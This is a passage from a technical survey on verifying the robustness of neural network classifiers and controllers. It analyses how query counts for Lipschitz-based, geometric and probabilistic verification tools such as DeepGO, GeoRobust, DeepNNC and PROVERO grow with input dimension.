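Converting from straight-line distance gives a similar result. Multiplying a constant for the ℓ2 norm by $\sqrt{d}$ makes it valid for the ℓ∞ norm, and this factor is 28 for a digit and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. In a network built to have an ℓ2 constant of 1, a lead of 0.6 certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.015 for a digit but only 0.0011 for the colour image, less than a third of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

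For a linear margin and the smallest valid $K$, the one-query bound is exact. The margin falls to $m(x_0) - Kr$ at the corner where every input moves in the direction that lowers it. If the bound is not positive, that corner is a counterexample or a tie, and more queries could not have made a proof possible.

### Nested searches

The nested scheme in DeepGO and DeepAgn leads to the same exponent. If every level requires $t$ evaluations and the search can't skip any, $d$ levels require $t^d$ queries. With seven evaluations per level, eight inputs require 5.8 million queries, ten require 282 million, and sixteen require $3.3 \times 10^{13}$.

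The value of $t$ also rises with $d$, because each level may contribute only $\varepsilon/d$ to a total error of $\varepsilon$. On a flat function, a level that uses $K$ as the constant for its own input then needs about $dK/2\varepsilon$ evaluations, and the total becomes

$$\left(\frac{dK}{2\varepsilon}\right)^d.$$

This is $d^d$ times the grid count, or almost 17 million times for eight inputs. A verifier can avoid this increase if it has a separate constant for each input and these constants add up to $K$. It can then give steeper inputs a larger share of the tolerance, which brings every level back to about $K/2\varepsilon$ evaluations.

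Zhang and colleagues tested how DeepAgn's running time depends on the number of perturbed pixels. They treat a change to $n$ pixels as an $n$-dimensional optimisation problem and report that the time "grows exponentially" with the number of pixels. Their case studies vary at most seven inputs, and Ruan and colleagues vary at most eight.

### What an adaptive search can save

Most functions are not flat, and a search can save queries by paying less attention to regions where the values are high. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* determines how much. The paper considers algorithms that know a valid $K$ and must return a guaranteed limit on their error. It proves that, for a fixed $d$, the best possible number of queries is nearly proportional to an integral. For minimisation, the integral is

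$$\int \frac{dx}{\big(w(x) - \min w + \varepsilon\big)^d}$$

over the whole set of permitted inputs. "Nearly" covers a logarithmic factor and constants that depend on $d$ and $K$.

The integral adds up the density of queries, meaning the number per unit of volume, at each point $x$. One query at $x$ rules out a cube with sides proportional to $w(x) - \min w + \varepsilon$, so the cube is large where $w$ is far above its minimum. The cube's volume is proportional to the $d$-th power of this sum, so the density of queries is proportional to one over that power.

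For a flat function, the integral is $1/\varepsilon^d$, and multiplying it by $(K/2)^d$ gives the grid count. The table applies the same factor to two functions that rise evenly in all directions from a minimum at the centre of the cube. It uses $K = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| Function | 8 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ | $10^{1{,}020}$ |
| Rises with slope $K/10$ | $9.8 \times 10^{6}$ | $10^{646}$ |
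| Rises with slope $K/2$ | 740 | $10^{204}$ |

With eight inputs, if the function rises steeply, nearly all of the cube lies well above the minimum. A few queries can rule out that region, which greatly reduces the total number needed. With 784 inputs, the reduction is even larger, but the search still needs far too many queries to be feasible.

We can divide the space around the minimum into shells, each twice as wide as the one inside it. Values are higher in the outer shells, so each query there rules out a larger cube, but the shell is larger in the same proportion. Every shell therefore takes about the same number of queries. That number grows like $(K/s)^d$, where $s$ is the actual slope, so $d$ stays in the exponent. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds only one shell, whereas for a flat function it multiplies the number of queries by $2^d$.

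These figures are values of the integral and do not predict the number of queries in an actual run. For eight inputs, the paper's constants for the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of more than $10^{36}$. The authors did not try to make them tight, and they doubt that anyone can remove the exponential dependence on $d$ at this level of generality. The theorem is much more informative about how the number of queries changes with $\varepsilon$ and the shape of the function than about how large that number is.

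Finding the minimum can take far fewer queries than proving that it is the minimum. On a flat function, any single query finds the minimum, but proving it takes about as many queries as a grid search. This lower bound on the number of queries applies even to an algorithm designed for one particular function, as long as its error bound must hold for every function that matches the query answers and has the constant $K$. To prove the lower bound, one adds or subtracts a bump that none of the queries touches.

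There is an exception if $K$ is exactly the steepest slope of the function. If $w$ falls with slope $K$ in every direction from the centre of a ball, a query at the centre gives a lower bound that $w$ reaches at the edge. A second query at the edge then completes the proof, in any number of dimensions. The paper treats such exact knowledge of $K$ as unrealistic for an otherwise unknown function.

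### Optimisers tested in up to 1,000 dimensions

Some recent optimisers have produced good results on problems with hundreds of inputs, despite these limits. *ECPv2* (Fourati, Alouini and Aggarwal, 2026) describes a method that does not need to know $K$. It draws random candidates and queries only those that could still be the best point, given its current estimate of the steepest slope. The team tested it on standard artificial functions with between 3 and 500 inputs, using 200 queries, and on another function with 1,000 inputs. It matched or outperformed similar optimisers and took less computing time.

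ECPv2 returns the best point it has found, without a bound that a verifier could use. With high probability, its error after $n$ queries is at most a constant times $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case. Halving this guaranteed error takes $2^d$ times as many queries. With 500 inputs, the factor $n^{-1/d}$ is still 0.99 after 200 queries. ECPv2's good results therefore reflect the shape of the test functions. Such a method could still help find counterexamples. ECPv2 also makes each decision faster by projecting the inputs into fewer dimensions when it calculates distances, but this doesn't reduce the number of queries that a proof requires.

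Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) aim for certificates in *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization*. Their method, CGP, handles functions with noisy outputs, so its guarantees hold with high probability. It tracks every point that could still be optimal and rules out the rest with a many-dimensional version of the saw-tooth bound. They call the plain version of CGP intractable above 15 dimensions.

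CGP-TR, a variant for larger problems, searches within small regions and certifies the best point only within a region. Its tests used 500 queries each on problems with 36, 60 and 100 inputs. A nine-dimensional cube already has 512 corners, so 500 queries cannot cover a region with 100 varying inputs unless each query covers a large part of it. In practice, the region must be so small that the function hardly changes within it, much as in a one-query proof. The paper's limit on the queries wasted in poor regions assumes such small regions. In each poor region, $K$ times the diameter must be at most an eighth of the gap between the region's best value and the overall optimum.

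Shihab and colleagues also report that the set of possible optima shrank to less than 5% of the original volume within 100 queries on all their benchmarks. In many dimensions, a set that has lost most of its volume can still be almost as wide as before. In 60 dimensions, for example, a cube with 5% of the original cube's volume still spans 95% of the range of every input.

According to the abstract, the number of queries grows like $\varepsilon^{-(2+\alpha)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and a smaller $\alpha$ means that fewer points come close to the optimum. For a smooth, isolated peak in $d$ dimensions, $\alpha$ is $d/2$. Halving the tolerance for such a peak in 100 dimensions would multiply the number of queries by $2^{52}$. Shihab and colleagues estimate a much lower $\alpha$ of 8.4 from the shrinkage in their 60-dimensional test. However, the full theorem also contains a factor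 of $K^d$, which the abstract leaves out.

### Is the problem NP-complete in the number of inputs?

Ruan and colleagues claim that their problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that change, and present this as an advantage over methods whose running time depends on the number of hidden neurons. An NP-completeness proof must show that a correct guess can be checked quickly, and that a fast algorithm for the problem would also solve a known hard problem quickly, here 3-SAT.

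For the first part, they propose guessing which inputs have to change and in what order, then optimising these inputs one at a time. This can miss the minimum. Let both inputs of

$$w(x_1, x_2) = 0.5 + |x_1 - x_2| - 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2)$$

vary between 0 and 1, and start at $(0, 0)$, where $w$ is 0.5. Raising either input alone increases $w$, so the procedure stays at $(0, 0)$ in either order. But raising both inputs together to $(1, 1)$ gives −0.5. If $w$ were a margin, the procedure would miss a violation. DeepGO's nested search does find this point, because it searches over $x_2$ again for each value of $x_1$, but that takes $t^d$ queries and is no longer a quick check.

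A better choice is to guess the counterexample itself and run the network on it once. Katz and colleagues used this argument for Reluplex. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out that it also has a gap, because the guessed numbers might have too many digits to write down in a reasonable time. They close the gap for networks made of piecewise linear functions such as the ReLU by guessing which piece each unit uses. This leaves a linear program, and a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution short enough to write down.

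For the second part, Ruan and colleagues turn a 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input $v$, where a positive value stands for true and a negative value for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-c)\big),$$

which is positive if the clause is true and zero if it is false. The function $w$ is the largest of the negated clause units. It is zero if any clause is false, and negative if all of them are true.

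The formula has a solution if and only if $w$ can fall below zero for some input. They wrongly conclude that it has one if and only if $w$ cannot reach zero. For example, "a or b or c" has a solution, yet $w$ reaches zero when all three variables are false.

They also round every input to 1 or −1 in their proof and claim that this never changes whether $w$ is zero. Sälzer and Lange object that replacing numbers by their signs does not work with addition. For example, −3 and −1 have the same sign, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1. This failure does not occur in the construction above, because the inner ReLUs remove negative numbers before the addition, but the rounding does fail at zero. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0, the unit for "a or b or c" outputs 0, but their proof rounds the inputs to 1, which changes the output to 3.

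Both errors are easy to repair. If $w$ is negative at some point, setting the variables with positive inputs to true and all others to false solves the formula, because every clause unit is positive there and so every clause contains at least one true term. Conversely, a solution written with 1 for true and −1 for false makes every clause unit at least 1, so $w$ is at most −1. With inputs between −1 and 1, the minimum is therefore 0 if the formula has no solution and at most −1 if it has one. The function's ℓ∞ constant is at most 3, and a tolerance of 0.5 is enough to tell the two cases apart, so the problem is hard even with a small constant and a large tolerance.

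Here, too, every variable adds units as well as an input, so the result does not show that the hardness lies in the inputs rather than the neurons. Other results separate the two. Sälzer and Lange prove that exact verification takes only polynomial time if the number of piecewise linear units stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. If the number of inputs $d$ is fixed instead, a verifier can list the network's linear regions in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with $d$. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that this brute-force listing has essentially the best possible dependence on $d$, even for a single hidden layer with only a few small weights per unit. In the worst case, exact verification of ReLU networks is therefore hard only if there are both many units and many varying inputs.

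Searching over inputs instead of activation patterns helps when few inputs vary, because the amount of work then depends on the number of inputs rather than the number of units. With eight varying pixels and a million units, a grid of ten values per pixel takes 100 million queries, far fewer than the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ patterns. But if all 784 pixels vary and the network has 300 units, the grid has $10^{784}$ points, far more than the $2^{300}$ patterns.

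### What the weights reveal

White-box verifiers often cope with thousands of varying inputs, as α,β-CROWN did in its proofs for VGG-16.

Such proofs are possible because the network's behaviour between queries can be worked out from its weights. If bound propagation establishes that no unit of a digit classifier changes state over the perturbation set, the margin is linear there and its minimum is easy to find. If the margin were already known to be linear, 785 queries would be enough to find the minimum without the weights, one at the original image and one for each of the 784 pixels to measure its slope. But those 785 outputs cannot prove that the margin is linear, and ruling out a lower margin between the queries with $K$ alone again takes exponentially many queries.

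Bound propagation does not have to divide the input set, and for a given network the work in the first layer grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$. If the bounds are too loose and the verifier splits the input ranges, the exponential growth returns, because halving every range once creates $2^d$ parts. Splitting on the states of undecided units avoids this. If ten units are undecided, there are at most 1,024 cases, whether 8 or 150,528 inputs vary.

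## Can the search be confined to a few dimensions?

The number of queries depends on how many numbers vary independently, and this can be far smaller than the number of values the network reads. Rotating a photograph changes every pixel, but a single angle determines all the new values. A verifier can therefore search over the angle and use a fixed formula to produce the image for each query. If $T_\theta(x_0)$ is the image that the parameters $\theta$ produce from the original $x_0$, and $\Theta$ is the set of permitted parameters, the property becomes

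$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} m\big(T_\theta(x_0)\big) > 0.$$

The number of varying inputs, $d$, is now the number of transformation parameters. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, but only four numbers are needed to rotate, scale and shift it.

### From four numbers to an image

Wang and colleagues built their verifier, GeoRobust, on this idea. For each position $(x', y')$ in the new image, it calculates the matching position in the original:

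$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda\cos\gamma & -\sin\gamma & t_1 \\ \sin\gamma & \lambda\cos\gamma & t_2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the angle, $\lambda$ is the scaling factor, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the shifts. The resulting position usually falls between pixels, so GeoRobust takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixel values. For example, a position three tenths of the way from a pixel with brightness 0.2 to its neighbour with brightness 0.8 gets a brightness of 0.38.

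The formula does not quite match its description. A rotation by $\gamma$ combined with scaling by $\lambda$ should multiply the sines by $\lambda$ too. For $\gamma = 20°$ and $\lambda = 1.1$, the printed matrix rotates by 18.3° and scales by 1.09. If the code follows the formula, the search never covers a 20° rotation combined with a scaling of 1.1, although both are within the stated limits.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how fast each pixel's brightness can change with each transformation parameter. So if the network has a Lipschitz constant, the transformation and network combined have one too. But the limit is too loose to use. For scaling, it is the image's width plus its height, or 448 for a 224 × 224 image. Over a scaling range of 0.2, this allows a change of almost 90 in a brightness that can only lie between 0 and 1.

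### Searching on a GPU

GeoRobust searches the parameters with DIRECT, which repeatedly divides the boxes that would be most promising for some value of $K$. Standard DIRECT selects only from the boxes with the lowest value for their size. GeoRobust divides up to $\alpha$ boxes of each size, because a GPU can evaluate a batch of images in little more time than a single one. It gives priority to boxes that would be the best choice over a wide range of $K$. It also sets a minimum box size, so the search eventually leaves a promising spot and explores elsewhere.

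The paper's convergence theorem states that after $T$ rounds, the best value found is above the true minimum by less than

$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/d},$$

where $K$ applies to parameters rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With four parameters and 150 rounds, the limit used in the ImageNet tests, this is $0.285K$. Halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. GeoRobust does not know $K$, so it cannot turn this into a number for a particular run.

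To decide whether an image is robust, GeoRobust uses an estimate instead. It takes the box with the lowest value at its centre, $c$, and calculates

$$m(c) - \hat K \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i,$$

where $\hat K$ is the steepest slope between queries so far and $s_i$ are the lengths of the box's sides. If the result is positive, the tool reports the image as verified.

This estimate relies on an observed slope, as DeepAgn does, and it ignores every box except the best one. Suppose that one parameter varies and $\hat K = 2$. The best box has a value of 0.30 at its centre and extends 0.01 to either side, so the estimate is 0.28. Another box has a value of 0.35 at its centre but extends 0.2 to either side, so with the same slope the margin there could fall to −0.05. A valid bound would also have to take the lowest result over all boxes.

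### How GeoRobust performed

Wang and colleagues first tested one parameter at a time on small images. The table shows the share of images that each tool reported as robust. DeepG uses the network's weights and bounds each pixel between straight lines, while TSS adds random noise to the transformation and gives a probabilistic guarantee. The last column shows the share of images for which a grid of 2,000 queries found no failure.

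| Data and transformation | DeepG | TSS | GeoRobust | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | at most 85.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| MNIST, scaling up to 30% | 85.0% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 62.5% | 70.6% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 10.6% | 63.6% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 30% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 63.4% | 63.4% |

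GeoRobust matched the grid with an average of 244 queries and took less than a second per image. The figures for DeepG and TSS come from earlier papers. Both tools count an image as robust only if they can rule out a failure, so they would report fewer robust images even if they made no mistakes. GeoRobust's verdicts are probably correct in nearly all these cases. For rotations of up to 50° in either direction, the grid points are only 0.05° apart, so any failure that the grid missed would have to lie between two neighbouring points.

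With several parameters, the grid is a weaker check. Wang and colleagues varied all four parameters on ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, with rotations of up to 20°, scaling by up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels. GeoRobust needed an average of 1,295 queries and 4.5 seconds per image, while a grid of 100,000 queries needed 251 seconds. Both gave 46%, but a grid of that size allows only about 18 values per parameter, so neighbouring angles are more than 2° apart.

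They then tested 18 ImageNet classifiers with the same four ranges. Some of the results are:

| Classifier | Parameters | Correct on unaltered images | No failure found | Reported as verified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gMLP | 19 million | 77.96% | 40.8% | 36.8% | 4.3 s |
| Inception v3 | 24 million | 73.6% | 28.2% | 24.2% | 4.6 s |
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.12% | 4.8 s |
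| ResNet101 | 45 million | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% | 5.8 s |
| Swin | 88 million | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% | 5.4 s |
| Large BEiT | 230 million | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% | 10.5 s |
| Large ViT | 300 million | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% | 10.4 s |

The failures are the most reliable part of these results, because anyone can check them. For Large BEiT, the most robust of the 18, GeoRobust found a failing transformation for 20% of the images. Images counted under "no failure found" but not under "verified" are undecided, and for ResNet50 they make up almost 23% of the total. ResNet50's verified share of 31.12% also conflicts with the 46% from the earlier test, which used the same ranges. The earlier test apparently used a different sample of images, since its accuracy on unaltered images was 74%, but this difference seems too small to explain the gap.

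Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks tend to be more robust to these transformations, and that adding layers helps more than widening them. There are clear exceptions, such as Swin, which has over four times as many parameters as gMLP but a much lower verified share.

### Bounding the pixels and reading the weights

Global optimisation can also be applied to the transformation alone. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use it to bound the brightness of each pixel, then pass these bounds to VENUS, a verifier that uses the network's weights. The brightness follows from a known formula, so they can calculate a valid Lipschitz constant for it.

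For each pixel, the method samples some parameter values and computes the brightness at each. For the lower bound, it fits straight lines that stay below all the sampled values and as close to them as possible. A line may still rise above the true brightness between samples. A branch-and-bound search with the known Lipschitz constant finds the largest such violation to within a tolerance of 0.01, and the method lowers the line by that amount. It computes the upper bound the same way. The printed algorithm returns the largest violation found, which can be smaller than the true maximum by up to the tolerance, so a sound bound also has to allow for that difference.

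The method improves on DeepG by using two line segments per bound instead of one. Suppose a pixel's brightness is $|\kappa|$ for a parameter $\kappa$ between −1 and 1. The best single-line bounds are then 0 and 1. With two segments, the lower bound can match $|\kappa|$ exactly, which halves the area between the bounds. The upper bound cannot follow the dip, because the region between the bounds must be convex for the verifier.

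Batten and colleagues compared one and two segments on 50 MNIST images, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. For a network with two convolutional layers, using two segments instead of one raised the share of images proved robust from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10°, and from 0% to 32% for shifts. Two-segment runs on this network averaged 17 to 28 minutes per problem. For a fully connected network with six layers, using two segments mainly helped to find counterexamples, and at most 2% of the images were proved robust.

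They also compared their method with DeepG on two of its benchmarks. On MNIST, with a 30° range of rotations split into ten segments, they certified 92.9% of images, against 87.8% for DeepG. On CIFAR-10, with small rotations and shears, they certified 66.0%, against 54.2% for DeepG. Most of the CIFAR-10 improvement came from the stronger verifier, since a single segment with VENUS already gave 65.0%.

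A certificate from this method covers every permitted angle and does not rely on an estimated slope, although rounding errors remain possible. However, the method needs the network's weights, and the largest network it was tested on had three layers. GeoRobust handles a network with 300 million parameters in about ten seconds but provides only an estimate. The 2026 work by Durand and colleagues on camera movements offers the same kind of proof as the first method.

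### Controllers with few state variables

A neural controller often reads only a few numbers, such as a vehicle's position and speed. Verifying its behaviour over many time steps is difficult because many tools pass an enclosing set of states from each step to the next, and their overestimates accumulate. Suppose the true motion rotates a square of states by 45° per step. A tool that encloses the result in an upright box enlarges the box by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ each time. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has not grown.

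DeepNNC avoids this wrapping effect by running a separate saw-tooth search over the starting states for each chosen time. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) proves that a valid $K$ exists for each search and shows how quickly it may grow with time.

If $L_x$ and $L_u$ limit how strongly the motion responds to the state and to the control signal, and $L_n$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, a step of length $\delta$ multiplies differences between states by at most

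$$(1 + L_u L_n \delta)\, e^{L_x \delta}.$$

With all three constants equal to 1 and a step of 0.1 seconds, this is 1.22. The product is about 50 after 20 steps and about 300 million after 100. The true $K$ may be much smaller, particularly if the controller steers different starting states towards the same path. DeepNNC estimates $K$ from its queries instead of using this product. The paper claims that the tool is sound even if the user interrupts it, but the proof assumes that the estimate is large enough.

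On six small control problems, DeepNNC took 0.4 to 3.7 seconds. Verisig 2.0, which analyses the network's internals, took 7 to 190 seconds where it gave a result. DeepNNC's reachable sets were also smaller than those of the other tools, but on two of the problems the difference from Verisig 2.0 was only 4% to 8%. That is a small gain given that DeepNNC's guarantee depends on an estimate.

Zhang and colleagues describe their sets as slightly larger than those from an exhaustive search with 1,000 points, but in most of the cases they list, the area is about twice as large, and in one it is 26 times as large. The most demanding test was an aircraft model with 12 state variables, six of which varied at the start. Searching a small part of the permitted starting states was enough for DeepNNC to find the model unsafe.

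*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) computes bounds on the uncertain $K$ from the network's weights before the search. Its branch and bound then encloses the reachable states without relying on observed slopes, but the network is no longer a black box.

For problems where more inputs vary, Zhang and colleagues suggest a space-filling curve, a single line that winds through the whole input set. The search would then have only one parameter, the position along the line. A parameter helps only if it leaves out most of the input space, but this line has to pass close to every point in the set, so the number of queries needed still grows exponentially with the original number of inputs.

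### A few pixels, but any of them

DeepGO's tests varied eight hand-picked pixels. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) addresses the harder question of how many pixels, anywhere in the image, can change before the label changes. Its tool, DeepTRE, uses the Hamming distance, the ℓ0 measure that counts changed values. The changed pixels may take any brightness.

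For each number of pixels $t$, the tool tests a grid of values on every group of $t$ pixels and records how far the confidence in the original label can fall. If even the largest fall leaves the label unchanged, it concludes that the image is safe against changes to any $t$ pixels. To find an upper bound, it applies the most damaging changes one after another until the label flips, then removes the unnecessary ones.

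Each group has only $t$ dimensions, but there are many groups. With ten values per pixel, a digit of 784 pixels requires:

| Changed pixels | Groups | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 7,840 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 31 million |
| 3 | 80 million | 80 billion |
| 8 | $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{26}$ |

The tool can wrongly conclude that an image is safe for two reasons. First, the grid can miss a failure between its points unless a valid $K$ rules one out. Second, the change that most reduces confidence in the original label may not be the one that flips it. For example, one change might leave the original label at 40% and two rivals at 30% each, while another leaves it at 45% and one rival at 50%. Only the second change flips the label, but the tool as described checks only the first. It should instead check the margin for every query.

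For images with 256 brightness levels, checking the margin at every level closes both gaps. A proof for single-pixel changes then takes $784 \times 256$, or about 200,000, queries. A proof for two-pixel changes takes about 20 billion queries, or less than six hours at a million queries per second. At the same rate, three-pixel changes take more than 40 years.

Ruan and colleagues searched changes of up to three pixels on digits shrunk to 14 × 14 and up to two on full-size digits. The average estimated safe radius for 5,300 of the small images was 2.1 pixels. On CIFAR-10, changing 2.6 pixels on average was enough to alter the label.

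In the 2019 conference version, Ruan, Wu and colleagues propose using the Hamming distance to approximate physical attacks, such as a sticker on a street sign. But a sticker of 20 × 20 pixels changes 400 pixels, so a guarantee for two or three pixels does not cover it. If the sticker's design is fixed, its position, size and angle can be described by only four parameters.

### A network that draws the inputs

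When no simple formula describes the relevant images, another network can generate them. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) included such a benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues list it again for 2026. A generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that this estimate matches the distance given to the generator.

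The verifier treats the two networks as one. The largest version of this combined network has 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, and the image is an intermediate result. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems. A query-only search is also conceivable, since ten values per input give 100,000 combinations.

A proof here shows that two trained networks are consistent with each other. If the generator draws the vehicle too large and the second network makes the matching mistake, the property can hold even though the image is wrong. The proof also does not cover camera images that the generator cannot produce.

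Reducing the number of inputs does not always make a search practical. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included an image classifier with 45,000 neurons in which 16 parameters controlled the changes to the image. Although 16 inputs are few for a white-box verifier, testing every combination of ten values for each would require $10^{16}$ queries, which would take more than 300 years at a million queries per second.

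### What a proof about rotation leaves out

A proof over a few parameters covers only the images those parameters can produce. For example, as the angle varies, the rotated versions of a digit form a curve in a 784-dimensional space. Almost any change to a single pixel produces an image off that curve.

Take a uniformly grey image, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels near its centre. Suppose the classifier's margin is

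$$m(x) = 0.6 - 100\,|x_1 - x_2|.$$

A small ReLU network can compute this function. Rotating the image leaves both pixels equally grey, so the margin is 0.6 at every angle, and a proof of robustness to rotation is correct. But brightening one of the pixels by 0.01 lowers the margin to −0.4 and changes the label.

Published results suggest a similar contrast in trained networks. GeoRobust reported that 98.2% of MNIST images were robust to rotations of up to 50°, while Ruan and colleagues found that changing one to three pixels could make other well-trained networks misclassify an image. Making a network robust to pixel changes also does little to make it robust to rotation. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Inception v3 with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a network more robust. Under the four geometric parameters, 27.0% of images were verified as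 robust for this version, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary one.

A valid Lipschitz constant $K$ for the network itself can extend the guarantee slightly beyond the rotated images. If the margin is at least 0.3 for every rotation and $K = 2$ in the ℓ∞ norm, then every image within 0.15 of a rotated one keeps its label. With $K = 60$, that distance is only 0.005, slightly more than one step on the 256-level brightness scale.

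In all these studies, the researchers or the benchmark's proposers chose the parameters. Their choices differ even for the same task. GeoRobust covers rotation, scaling and shifts, while the model that Batten and colleagues describe also includes shear, brightness and contrast. Adding these three to GeoRobust would take it from four parameters to seven. With ten values per parameter, a grid search would grow from 10,000 to 10 million queries. At the speed of the ResNet50 grid search, the larger grid would take about seven hours per image.

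The search cannot reveal a missing parameter, because every query belongs to the chosen family. An attack that may change any pixel can expose one, as can errors on real photographs. Engineers can also take new photographs of the same object and look for the parameter values that best reproduce each one from the original. If a clear difference remains, the family leaves out something that happens in practice, such as a shadow or motion blur. This check depends on which photographs they collect, so it cannot prove that the family is wide enough.

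## What is gained by accepting a probability instead of a proof?

A random test takes the same number of queries whether 4 inputs vary or 150,528, because it only estimates how often the property fails on inputs drawn at random from the perturbation set. This is easier than determining whether the property ever fails.

### How many passed tests limit the failure rate

Suppose the property fails on a fraction $p$ of the inputs. The fraction refers to a stated distribution, for example one in which every permitted image is equally likely. One random query then passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent queries all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. This probability is at most $\delta$ if

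$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = \delta = 0.001$, the formula gives 6,905 samples. If that many random images all pass, an engineer can claim with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This confidence means that if the true rate were 0.1% or more, at most one such test in 1,000 would end without a failure. An engineer who certifies 1,000 images this way should therefore allow for one certificate to be wrong by chance.

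The formula does not depend on the number of varying inputs $d$ or on a Lipschitz constant, and halving the allowed failure rate only doubles the number of queries needed. A limit of one failure in a billion requires 6.9 billion queries without a failure, which takes just under two hours at a million queries per second.

### A failure that random tests miss

Return to the digit 7, whose 784 pixels may each change by up to 0.1, and suppose its margin is

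$$m(x) = 1 - 0.05 \sum_{i=1}^{784} (x_i - x_{0,i}).$$

In a random image, some pixels get brighter and others darker, so their effects on the margin nearly cancel, and it typically stays within about 0.08 of 1. A standard bound on such sums puts the chance of a negative margin below $10^{-33}$, so 6,905 random tests, or even a trillion, will almost certainly all pass.

But if every pixel gets brighter by 0.026, about a quarter of the permitted amount, the margin becomes negative. An attack that follows the gradient finds such an image immediately. An attacker who can only submit queries can use 785 of them to measure the margin's slope for each pixel, then move every pixel in the direction that lowers the margin.

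The engineer's certificate is still correct, because the failure rate is below 0.1%. The amount of testing needed no longer depends on the number of inputs, but the meaning of the result still does. In 784 dimensions, a region that covers half of every pixel's range fills only $10^{-236}$ of the perturbation set, so random images almost never land in it, even if an attacker can easily reach it.

### PROVERO: is the failure rate below a threshold?

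The zero-failure test rejects a network after a single failure, even if the user would accept a few. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduced PROVERO, a tool that compares the failure rate with a threshold $\theta$. If the rate is at most $\theta$, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the rate is above $\theta + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a tolerance, it returns "no" with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the rate is between these two cases, it may return either answer.

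A "yes" therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is at most $\theta + \eta$. In one set of experiments on handwritten digits, the threshold $\theta$ was 0.0001 and $\eta$ was 0.001, so a "yes" supported a bound of 0.11%, eleven times the threshold.

For $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the standard formula requires more than 55 million queries to estimate the rate to within the tolerance. PROVERO saves queries by starting with coarse comparisons, which need few samples if the true rate is far from the threshold. If the rate in this example is 0.3, PROVERO can answer "no" after 4,246 queries. If the coarse comparisons are inconclusive, it halves the intervals it compares until they are as narrow as $\eta$. It divides $\delta$ among the comparisons so that the chance of any error is at most $\delta$.

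On the digit networks with $\theta = 0.0001$, PROVERO used about 80,000 queries per image. A zero-failure test needs 4,185 queries to support the same limit of 0.11% with 99% confidence, but about a third of the time it would reject a network that fails once in 10,000 images, even though that network meets the threshold. Most of PROVERO's additional queries serve to avoid such rejections.

Baluta and colleagues tested 38 networks, the largest of which, DenseNet121, has almost 50 million hidden units. For VGG16 with $\theta = \eta = 0.001$, they report an average of about 658,000 queries per image in one place and 737,000 in another. ERAN, a verifier that reads the weights, reached its time limit on all five ImageNet networks. PROVERO assumes only that the samples are independent, so a network must not carry information from one query to the next. An online service that remembers earlier requests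 would violate this assumption.

The team also looked for the largest radius at which PROVERO still finds a failure rate below about 0.1%. They compared it with the smallest perturbation that succeeded in each of two gradient-based attacks. Across images, the correlation averaged 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for the other, although for some networks it was below 0.5. This radius can therefore help compare how hard different images or networks are to attack.

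A probabilistic guarantee doesn't give a safe radius. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, ran PROVERO on 12 digit networks and found that it usually certified radii above 100 on the 255-step brightness scale. An attack found adversarial examples well inside these radii. These examples don't contradict PROVERO's guarantee, which allows for rare failures, but they show that the gap in the invented example above also occurs in trained networks.

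### DeepPAC: learning a simpler function

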